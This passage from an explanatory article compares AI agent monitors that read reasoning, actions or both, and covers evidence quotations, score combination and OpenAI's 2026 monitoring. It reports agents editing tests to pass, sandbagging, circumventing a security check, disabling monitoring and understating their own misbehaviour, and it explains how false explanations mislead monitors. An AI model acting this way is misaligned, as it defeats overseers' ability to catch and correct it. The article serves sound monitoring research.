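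Whether that's a fault depends on the monitor's job. In the `parse_price` task, the transcript that scores 65 would contain a plan to change the test followed by a repair of the function, while the transcript that scores 30 would contain the forbidden edit along with reasoning about an honest repair. With a threshold of 50, the monitor would flag the run that left the test alone and clear the run that changed it. That would be a serious error for a monitor meant to catch forbidden edits, but a less serious one for a monitor meant to detect bad intentions.

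Mean scores can also hide how many verdicts would change. A mean of 30 could come from every run scoring 30, or from three runs in ten scoring 100 and the rest scoring 0. At a threshold of 50, the monitor would flag none of the runs in the first case and 30% in the second, so the tester should also report the flag rate for each of the four combinations.

### Odd transcripts and different questions

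Combining the reasoning from one run with the actions from another can produce a transcript that no agent would write. For example, the agent may say it will open the test file and then open the function instead. A monitor might flag this mismatch regardless of how it would rate the reasoning or the actions separately.

If the mismatch adds the same number of points to both mixed transcripts, it doesn't affect the averages. Suppose it adds 2.5 points to each. Without it, the mixed scores would be 62.5 and 27.5, and the average effects would still be 52.5 and 17.5. But the difference between the 55-point and 50-point effects of reasoning would disappear, so the mismatch could account for all of it.

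An uneven penalty is more damaging. If 20 of the 65 points came from the mismatch between a dishonest plan and honest work, and the other mixed transcript had no penalty, the true effects would be 42.5 for reasoning and 27.5 for actions. A tester can check for a general mismatch penalty by swapping the reasoning between two honest runs of the same task. Any rise in suspicion must come from the mismatch, since neither run contains misbehaviour. Shorter replacements also help, because changing one sentence next to the suspect action creates fewer contradictions than replacing all the reasoning.

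Results for judges that assess whether an agent succeeded don't transfer directly to monitors that look for misbehaviour. An agent that clicks the wrong date has failed, but it hasn't necessarily done anything dishonest. The agent that edits the `parse_price` test, meanwhile, might look successful to a judge shown twelve passing tests.

Missing evidence can also make a judge of success too strict and a monitor of misbehaviour too lenient. Without the agent's reasoning, the judge may reject a good run because it finds too little evidence that the agent finished the task, and the monitor may clear a bad run because it finds too little evidence of wrongdoing. METR's monitors cleared bad runs more often when they couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning.

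## What monitors quote as their evidence

Asking a monitor to quote the passages behind its verdict takes one call per transcript, whereas removing or replacing parts of the transcript takes several. Researchers can then count how many of the quoted passages come from the reasoning, the actions and the final output. In the `parse_price` run, a monitor might quote a line of reasoning ("Quicker to change what the test expects") or an action (the edit that replaces 1200.5 with 1). The count shows what verdicts rest on only if the monitor relied on the passages it quoted.

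### Reports with verbatim evidence

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA and the moral scenarios in MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Each prompt contained one of eight cues that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in metadata.

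The researchers then designed a report format called MoME, in which a monitor names a category of misbehaviour, quotes evidence word for word and explains how the evidence supports the charge. They used it to train a monitor on reports that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano had written about one of the six models, Qwen3-4B. They kept a report only if it followed the format and its quotations exactly matched the model's reasoning or answer. They also sorted the reports by whether the verdict was right:

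| What the model did | Monitor's verdict | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | Not flagged | Good |
| Switched to the cued option in its reasoning or answer | Flagged | Good |
| Went wrong in its reasoning or answer | Not flagged | Bad |
| Answered correctly | Flagged | Bad |
| Followed the cue in its reasoning | Not flagged | Bad |

These categories are used to grade the verdict, and the exact-match check shows only that the quoted words exist. A report with a correct verdict and an irrelevant quotation would pass both checks.

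A genuine quotation can also support a false accusation. In one of the paper's examples, the metadata gave C as the answer. The model noticed this, suspected that the metadata was wrong and kept its own answer, B. The monitor still accused the model of relying on the metadata. The line "But the metadata says C" appears in the model's reasoning, so the filter would have accepted it as evidence.

The trained monitor scored highest on six of the eight cue types, but the scoring formula is unreliable. It multiplies the share of runs the monitor didn't flag by the share that followed the cue, and treats the product as the share of misbehaviour missed. It estimates false alarms the same way. Multiplying these rates is valid only if the monitor's flags are independent of whether the model followed the cue. Suppose 20 of 100 runs follow the cue and a perfect monitor flags exactly those 20. The formula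 gives it 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% missed, 16% false alarms and a score of 84 out of 100. A monitor that flags nothing scores higher, at 89, with 20% missed and no false alarms.

### Counting quotations by part

Yang, Wu and colleagues don't report how many quotations came from the reasoning and how many from the final answer. Such a count would need adjusting for the length of each part. If the reasoning makes up 90% of the text, a monitor that quoted passages at random would take about 90% of its quotations from the reasoning.

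An exact-match filter can skew the count too. *TenetBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow professional codes of ethics, checked the evidence that a judge quoted for 1,343 violation verdicts and found only 62.3% of the quotations word for word in the answers. Another 288 lacked only the answer's formatting symbols, 133 were shortened or reordered, and just 85 didn't occur at all. If an agent formats its final report but not its reasoning, a strict filter will discard more quotations from the report and make the reasoning look more important.

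Numbering the passages avoids the matching problem. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divides records of real coding sessions into passages, each either a paragraph from the agent's messages or a tool call with its result. Each passage has its own number, which a monitor can cite and a program can look up. Human reviewers also checked which passages were the minimum needed to support each finding. Testers can use these labels to check whether a monitor cited good evidence, but not whether it used that evidence to reach its verdict.

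### How asking for quotations changes the verdict

Quoting can change the verdicts it is supposed to explain. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested monitors on 1,505 misbehaving responses, each paired with a harmless one. One prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict. The other also asked for categories of misbehaviour and exact quotations. The paper gives detailed results for four monitors:

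| Monitor | Catch rate, plain prompt | Catch rate, with quotations | False alarms, plain prompt | False alarms, with quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 75% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 87% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 93% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 80% | 39% | 36% |

All four monitors caught more misbehaviour when they had to quote evidence, but three of them also raised many more false alarms. Balanced accuracy fell by 3.5 to 7 points for those three and rose by 6.5 for Qwen3-14B.

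The researchers suggest that asking monitors for evidence encourages them to read too much into text that is easy to quote. On safety and permission violations, which often appear openly in the response, Gemini's false alarms rose from 40% to 66%. They expect quoting to help less with sycophancy, because a user's opinion may influence the whole response without being obvious in any one sentence. DeepSeek-V3 did catch slightly less sycophancy with the evidence prompt, but the other three monitors caught more.

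The prompts differ in another way that could explain the false alarms. With the evidence prompt, the monitor has to look for misbehaviour and also for "misbehavior-driven features" that could reduce safety or reliability. This broader target might lead a monitor to flag more harmless responses even if it didn't have to quote anything. A fair test would use the same definition of misbehaviour in both prompts.

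A tester can't assume that quotations from the second prompt explain verdicts from the first. If the deployed monitor returns only a score, the tester can collect quotations in a separate call and then check whether the quoted passages affect the deployed monitor's score.

### When an agent reports itself

An agent can also quote its own misbehaviour. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models tools to report themselves to an AI or human monitor during a task. Each report had to include the type of misbehaviour, its severity and an exact quotation from the agent's own thoughts, actions or output. The tasks tested for sycophancy, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and bias.

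GPT-5, serving as an external judge, read each whole session and filled in most of the same fields. Its verdicts determined which cases warranted a report. When reporting was optional, the agents reported in only about 16% of those cases on average. Requiring or rewarding use of the tools produced many more reports, including some on cases the judge had cleared.

The paper concludes that agents never report high-severity misbehaviour, but its appendix shows that they reported some serious cases as minor. The judge rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high severity. The agents rated 474 of them low and none high.

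A self-report is therefore different evidence from a monitor's verdict, even when both use the same form. The agent decides whether and when to report and which words to show. It may report before it produces its final output, and its silence doesn't mean that it behaved well. A monitor judges every session it receives and can quote passages that the agent would not have reported. Even an honest self-report shows only what the agent treats as incriminating, which may differ from what a monitor would rely on.

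The judge in this study read all of the agent's tool calls, presumably including any self-reports, so some of its verdicts may rest on the agent's confession as well as on the behaviour it describes. A tester should remove these reports before measuring what other evidence the judge uses.

### Quotations chosen after the verdict

Both evidence prompts from the two teams led by Yang require the verdict first and the quotations afterwards. Language models write in order, so a monitor that doesn't reason before answering gives its verdict before it looks for evidence. A reasoning monitor may find the evidence earlier, but the quotations alone don't show whether it did.

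In research on citations in AI-written answers, post-rationalisation means citing a source that supports an answer but wasn't used to produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that can already name Berlin as the capital of Germany and then finds a document to cite that says the same.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), a model answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of a sentence into a passage the model hadn't cited for it and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. On one set of Wikipedia questions, the citation moved to the altered passage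 for 52 of 371 sentences (14%), although the original source was still available. The model was small (7 billion parameters) and was answering questions, not judging an agent. Still, a monitor that matches wording in the same way might quote an agent's description of an edit when the edit itself had led to the verdict.

A monitor may also fail to quote the evidence that decided its verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges' verdicts shifted with labels giving a response's supposed author or date, but their explanations never mentioned the labels. Sometimes the evidence is an absence, which can't be quoted. In the self-report study, GPT-5 had instructions to assume that the agent had used a hint if the agent showed no reasoning and gave the hinted answer. The verdict then depends on a missing derivation, but the judge still has to quote something, most likely the answer, so the verdict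 would be counted as based on the final output.

As one remedy, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes that a judge first finalize its notes and cited passages, then base its scores strictly on them. This prevents the judge from searching for support after it has decided, but it may still ignore the evidence it recorded. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling, and often ruled one way despite listing evidence for the other.

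### Deleting the quoted passage

A tester can check whether a quotation mattered by deleting it and running the monitor again. The comparison needs a control, because any deletion might change the verdict:

1. Collect flagged runs and ask the monitor for the passage that best supports each verdict.
2. Find the passage in the transcript and record which part it comes from.
3. Make a copy of the transcript without that passage.
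4. Make another copy without an unquoted passage of equal length from the same part. Choose this passage at random from those of the same kind, such as whole sentences or whole commands.
5. Run the original and both copies in one session, with the same prompt.
6. Compare the scores and repeat with other control passages, because one may happen to contain evidence too.

Let $s_0$ be the suspicion score for the original, $s_q$ the score without the quoted passage and $s_c$ the score without the control passage. The effect of the quotation is the extra drop that its deletion causes:

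$$(s_0-s_q)-(s_0-s_c)=s_c-s_q.$$

If the original score is 85, and it falls to 40 when the quotation is deleted but only to 80 when an ordinary passage is deleted, the drops are 45 and 5 points. The quotation therefore accounts for 40 of the 45 points. The original score cancels out of the formula, but it helps check whether the monitor gives the same score when nothing has changed.

The control also corrects for how the tester chose the runs. Every run in the sample was flagged once, so a few borderline ones will go unflagged on a second reading by chance. Khan and Bhuyan show how misleading an uncontrolled rate can be. In one version of their test, the model cited the altered passage 79–90% of the time. It had cited that passage elsewhere in every original answer, so the alteration had made the citation less common. Without that comparison, the rate would look like a large effect.

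Here is an invented result for 100 flagged runs, with one quotation from each:

| Part quoted | Runs | Cleared without the quotation | Cleared without the control passage | Extra runs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 60 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Actions | 30 | 21 | 3 | 18 |
| Final output | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Deleting the actions the monitor quoted changed more verdicts than deleting the reasoning it quoted, even though it quoted reasoning twice as often.

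A verdict may stay the same after the deletion because another part contains the same evidence. For instance, if the monitor quotes the plan in the `parse_price` run, the tester can delete the plan and ask for a new quotation. If the monitor then quotes the edit, and clears the run only when both passages are deleted, either one alone was enough to keep the flag.

Some verdicts may stay the same even when all the relevant evidence is removed. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the evidence for 300 claims with material about other claims. A judge model with 9 billion parameters still reached a decision on 43 of them, and 33 of those decisions matched those it had made with the correct evidence. A monitor that does this may be relying on the task description or on its general expectations about agents.

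The check also has to be repeated for each monitor. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) deleted the relevant rule from compliance cases and looked for correct verdicts that became wrong. Each of four general-purpose models had between 94 and 187 such cases, but only six cases were common to all four.

Short final outputs are hard to test this way. The closing report in the `parse_price` run has only two sentences, so it may not contain a suitable control passage, and replacing a sentence would work better than deleting it.

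Testers who collect quotations only from flagged runs also miss any excuse that led the monitor to clear an agent. For cleared runs, they can ask the monitor to quote the passage that best supports clearing the agent, then apply the same check in reverse. For example, when Claude Opus 4 accepted another agent's claim of backward compatibility, a tester could have deleted the claim, kept the code and seen whether the monitor now flagged the run.

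## Which parts to show a monitor, and whether to score them together or separately

A monitor can read the whole transcript at once, read only one part, or read parts separately and combine the results. A hybrid monitor scores the reasoning and the actions separately, then combines the scores.

| Arrangement | Cost | What it tends to miss | Typical false alarms | Dependence on truthful reasoning |
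|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one reading | One long reading | Runs where the agent explains the evidence away | Depends on how the monitor weighs the parts | High, if the monitor believes the explanations |
| Actions only | One shorter reading | Misbehaviour that looks like ordinary work | Honest mistakes, unusual but permitted actions | None, though messages and code comments can still mislead |
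| Reasoning only | One shorter reading | Anything the agent doesn't write about | Plans that the agent considered and dropped | Complete |
| Separate readings, flagging if either flags | Two shorter readings | Evidence that appears only when the parts are compared | Those of both readings | Partial: a false explanation can't cancel a flag from the actions |

Separate readings can take only slightly more tokens than a single full one. Suppose a transcript has 2,000 tokens of task, 20,000 of reasoning, 25,000 of actions and observations, and 1,000 of final output. A full reading takes 48,000 tokens. One reading of the task and reasoning (22,000) plus another of everything except the reasoning (28,000) takes 50,000. A full reading plus the reading without the reasoning takes 76,000, or 58% more than the full reading alone.

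A monitor that reads parts of the transcript separately can miss mismatches between them. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring*, when the best monitors explained their correct flags, a common clue was a mismatch between what the agent told the user and what its tools did. A monitor can notice this only if it reads both. Similarly, a monitor that scores the reasoning and the actions separately can't detect an agent that plans one thing and does another, unless one of the two looks bad by itself.

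### Ways of combining two scores

A weighted average of the reasoning score $s_R$ and the action score $s_A$ is

$$s = w\,s_R+(1-w)\,s_A,$$

where $w$ is the weight on reasoning. The alternative is to take the higher of the two scores. These rules can rank the same runs differently, as in this invented example:

| | Reasoning score | Action score | Average, $w=0.5$ | Average, $w=0.7$ | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
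| Run 1 | 95 | 20 | 57.5 | 72.5 | 95 |
| Run 2 | 60 | 65 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 65 |

Run 1 has one alarming part and run 2 has two mildly suspicious ones. The equal average ranks run 2 as more suspicious, while the maximum ranks run 1 higher. If most misbehaviour leaves evidence in only one part, the maximum is the better choice, because in an average a low score on one part can offset a high score on another.

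Taking the maximum works only if the two scores are on the same scale. Otherwise, the monitor that gives higher scores to harmless runs will determine nearly every verdict. One remedy is to replace each score with the percentage of harmless runs that scored lower on that monitor. Flagging every run whose maximum is above 99 then means flagging any run that either monitor scores higher than more than 99% of harmless runs. An operator can also set the two thresholds separately and allow more false alarms from the better monitor.

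Requiring both readings to flag reduces false alarms but increases misses. In Anthropic's two-stage classifier for Claude Code, adding the second, more careful stage had both effects.

Runs with no reasoning need a separate scoring rule. If the monitor gives an empty reasoning section a score of 0, averaging that with an action score of 95 gives 47.5, and the run may pass. The operator could use the action score alone for these runs, with a threshold set using similar runs.

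Monitors in a hybrid should return graded scores rather than only yes-or-no answers. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring*, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a partial AUROC of about 0.27 on synthetic transcripts when it gave one yes-or-no answer. Averaging five such answers raised this to 0.495 with five times the compute, but a single score from 1 to 10 reached 0.905. The paper also reports that choosing the best of 15 prompts worked about as well as much heavier tuning, which often overfitted. This tuning was applied to prompts, not to a rule for combining scores, but overfitting is also a reason for an operator with few known bad runs to keep that rule simple.

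### How much a second reading adds

Suppose a reasoning monitor catches 60% of misbehaving runs and an action monitor catches 40%, each at a 1% false alarm rate. The operator flags a run if either monitor does. If the monitors' errors are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of misbehaving runs, so together they catch 76%. The false alarm rate rises to $1-0.99^2=1.99\%$.

Independence is only one possibility. Out of 100 misbehaving runs:

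| How the catches overlap | Caught by both | Reasoning monitor only | Action monitor only | Missed by both | Combined catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| Independent errors | 24 | 36 | 16 | 24 | 76% |
| No overlap | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

With complete overlap, the action monitor adds cost and perhaps false alarms but catches no extra runs. A weaker monitor with less overlap would be more useful. If it caught only 20% of the runs, but 15 percentage points of that were new, the combined catch rate would rise to 75%.

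Even the gain from 60% to 76% overstates the benefit of combining the monitors, because the operator now accepts twice as many false alarms, and the reasoning monitor alone would also catch more at a 2% false alarm rate. For a fair comparison, the operator could tighten each monitor's threshold to a 0.5% false alarm rate, which keeps the total near 1%. Suppose the two monitors then catch 54% and 34%. Together they catch about 70% if their errors are independent, which is 10 points more than the reasoning monitor alone at 1%, but only 54% if their catches overlap completely, which is worse than the reasoning monitor alone.

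Monitors' errors are also less likely to be independent than they seem, because some runs are harder for every monitor. Suppose half of the misbehaving runs are blatant and half are subtle. The reasoning monitor catches 90% of the blatant runs and 30% of the subtle ones, and the action monitor catches 70% and 10%. Their overall rates are still 60% and 40%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, together they catch 97% of the blatant runs and 37% of the subtle ones, for a combined rate of 67% instead of 76%.

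The reverse can happen when the two monitors are good at catching different cases. If the reasoning monitor catches 30% of one half of the cases and 90% of the other, while the action monitor catches 70% and 10%, they catch 85% together. METR's side tasks give some reason to hope for this, since the evidence was in conspicuous tool use for some tasks and almost entirely in the reasoning for others.

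### Measuring the overlap

To measure overlap, the operator runs both monitors on the same known misbehaving runs, at the thresholds intended for use, and counts how many runs each monitor catches alone, how many both catch and how many neither does. The most useful figure is $r$, the share of the first monitor's misses that the second monitor catches. If $p$ is the first monitor's catch rate, the combined rate is

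$$C=p+(1-p)\,r.$$

In the example with independent errors, the action monitor catches 16 of the 40 runs that the reasoning monitor missed, so $r$ is 40%, the same as the action monitor's overall catch rate. An $r$ below that rate means that the two monitors tend to miss the same runs. Because the estimate uses only the 40 misses, its 95% interval is roughly 25% to 55%, even before allowing for runs that share a task.

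The operator needs the same counts for harmless runs. If both monitors flag the same odd but innocent behaviour, the combined false alarm rate may stay close to 1%. If they flag different behaviour, it approaches 2%, and reviewers have about twice as many false alarms to check.

Breaking the counts down by type of misbehaviour shows where a second monitor helps. The breakdown also matters if the mix of cases changes, because a hybrid tested mainly on blatant sabotage may help much less when the real misbehaviour is subtle.

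Using two different models as monitors doesn't guarantee different errors. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* told the filter for its synthetic data which attack the agent had been instructed to carry out, because a filter that looked for the same things as the monitor, in the same information, was expected to share the monitor's blind spots. Showing monitors different parts of the transcript is one way to give them different information, but if the agent describes every edit in its reasoning, both monitors still get much the same evidence.

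### When to leave the reasoning out

Reading only the actions is a sensible default if the operator can't get the raw reasoning or has good reason to distrust it. Summaries of the reasoning are a poor substitute when they aren't consistently available. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found up to 80% of reasoning summaries missing on long simulated cyber tasks. At that rate, a monitor tuned on transcripts with summaries would lack them most of the time.

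*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* withholds the agent's reasoning from the monitor for three reasons: training can make reasoning hard to read, reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and future models may not write any. The paper still treats reasoning as a useful addition when it is trustworthy.

In some of the misses in that study, the agent disclosed a suspicious action but described it as harmless. An operator who distrusts the agent's account may therefore need to strip out its messages and comments as well.

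Showing a monitor only the agent's actions is often sufficient when the aim is to prevent serious damage. OpenAI reports that, for many severe kinds of misalignment, highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for an action-only monitor to flag them.

### The case for keeping the reasoning

Some misbehaviour looks the same as incompetence. If a model does badly on a safety evaluation, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. OpenAI cites this as a case where monitoring actions alone is not enough and monitoring reasoning could help.

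OpenAI's tests support showing monitors the agent's reasoning. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol monitor the newer GPT-6 Astra on tasks that included hints, impossible coding problems and covert side tasks. Monitors that read either the reasoning alone or the full transcript did substantially better, on average across the tasks, than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The comparison counted both catches and false alarms.

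OpenAI has also said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had the monitor been running. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* uses this to illustrate what developers stand to lose. But OpenAI made this judgement after the attack, and it doesn't show whether a monitor reading only the agents' actions would have caught the attack too.

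The counterargument is that reasoning is becoming worse evidence. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths when the monitor read only the reasoning, and at most output lengths when it read everything. Much of the gap came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning. But longer reasoning didn't solve the problem on health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, while Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

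Astra also depends less on written reasoning. The AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra has a 50% chance of solving a maths problem that takes a person about 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure.

Astra's actions, by contrast, were easier to monitor than its predecessor's, but only part of that improvement is real. On two sets of questions, Astra cited the hint more often in its final answers, which OpenAI includes in its "action-only" scope and counts as a clear gain. On a covert side task, Astra scored as easier to monitor because it hid the violation less well. OpenAI dismisses the gains on two other tasks as monitor errors, saying that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning had misled the monitor. That explanation is puzzling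 because an action-only monitor shouldn't have read the reasoning.

These results give operators good reason not to depend on reasoning, but little reason to discard it. An operator can let reasoning add flags but never remove them. One reading would cover the full transcript for context, and a separate reading would cover only the actions, with its flags kept however the agent explained itself. This protects against false explanations but not against reasoning that leaves out the misbehavior, and it is likely to cause some false alarms. On the impossible coding tasks, some of GPT-5.6 Sol's harmless runs looked suspicious because its reasoning included hacks that it had tried and then reversed.

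Those extra alarms may be too disruptive if the monitor interrupts people's work. But judging from actions alone also produces false alarms, since several judges of web agents became worse at recognising successful runs when the reasoning was removed. Such a monitor might act on its own only when the actions provide clear evidence, and send cases that rest on reasoning to a reviewer.

### How OpenAI monitored its agents in 2026

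OpenAI's approach changed after it gave some employees a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. The individual steps could look acceptable, but together they led to something nobody would have approved. The model had been open about getting around a security check, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so a monitor that read them would have had the evidence.

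OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low severity.

That is encouraging, but the post gives no catch rate or false alarm rate. It also doesn't compare the new monitor with one that judges each action separately, so it doesn't show how much reading the whole sequence helps. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning the system to interrupt people less.

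Reading the whole sequence can take a lot of compute. A monitor that rereads from the beginning after each of 50 equally long steps reads the equivalent of 1,275 steps, unless it can reuse its earlier work. Checking only after every tenth step would cut this to 150, but the agent could take up to nine more steps before the next check.

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools. The monitor reads reasoning and actions together in real time and intervenes when it detects severe misalignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a "significant compute cost" and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection, with the model's own alignment as the main one. It also concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

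Lower monitorability makes the evidence about that main layer harder to interpret. OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models and used its monitor to classify the results. The monitor flagged GPT-5.6 Sol for serious misbehaviour 73 times and Astra 34 times, a drop of 53%. But a model can receive fewer flags because it misbehaves less or because the monitor catches less of what it does. If the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, with no false alarms, the same flags would mean that misbehaviour had fallen by only about 38%. The actual effect of lower monitorability on these counts may be small, because the serious category includes conspicuous acts such as deleting cloud data or disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI advises reading its alignment results alongside the limits of its monitoring.

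*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the release of OpenAI's Astra model, praises most of the company's statements but argues that they seem to play down how much monitorability has been lost. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, calls for an industry-wide standard on monitorability with detailed technical specifications.

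### What developers should report

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers disclose five things. Three concern the reasoning: whether qualified outsiders can read it and check the model's architecture, how easily a person can follow it, and how faithfully it reflects the model's computation. The other two concern the monitor. For "detection", developers would report the proportion of harmful behaviour the monitor misses and any important differences between the monitor tested and the one in production. For "uplift", they would report how much difference access to reasoning makes, with results for action-only, reasoning-only and full-transcript monitors in each threat scenario.

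OpenAI's tests give the monitor a specific question about each run, such as whether a hint influenced the answer. A production monitor has to detect problems without being told what kind to look for, so its catch rates could be lower and the best scope for it could be different.

A shrinking uplift is also hard to interpret without the separate results. The paper points out that the uplift may shrink because the reasoning has become less informative or because action monitors have improved. The first would be a warning, and the second would be good news.

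In the paper's audit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all get full marks for uplift and partial marks for everything else. Full marks look generous for Anthropic, because the paper describes it as publishing results with and without access to reasoning, which leaves out the reasoning-only monitor that the proposal asks for. The companies also use different tasks and measures, so readers can't compare their uplift figures directly.

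Anyone who publishes results for a monitor can make its scope clear by reporting:

- which parts it read, including where messages between tool calls, tool results and code comments went;
- whether the reasoning was raw or summarised, and how often it was missing;
- whether the monitor judged single actions or whole runs, and whether it worked live or afterwards;
- the combining rule, weights and thresholds, and how missing scores were handled;
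- catch rates for each scope and type of misbehaviour, at the same false alarm rate for whole runs;
- for any two readings, how many runs both flagged, only one flagged and neither flagged, with separate counts for misbehaving and harmless runs;
- how the tested monitor differs from the one in use.
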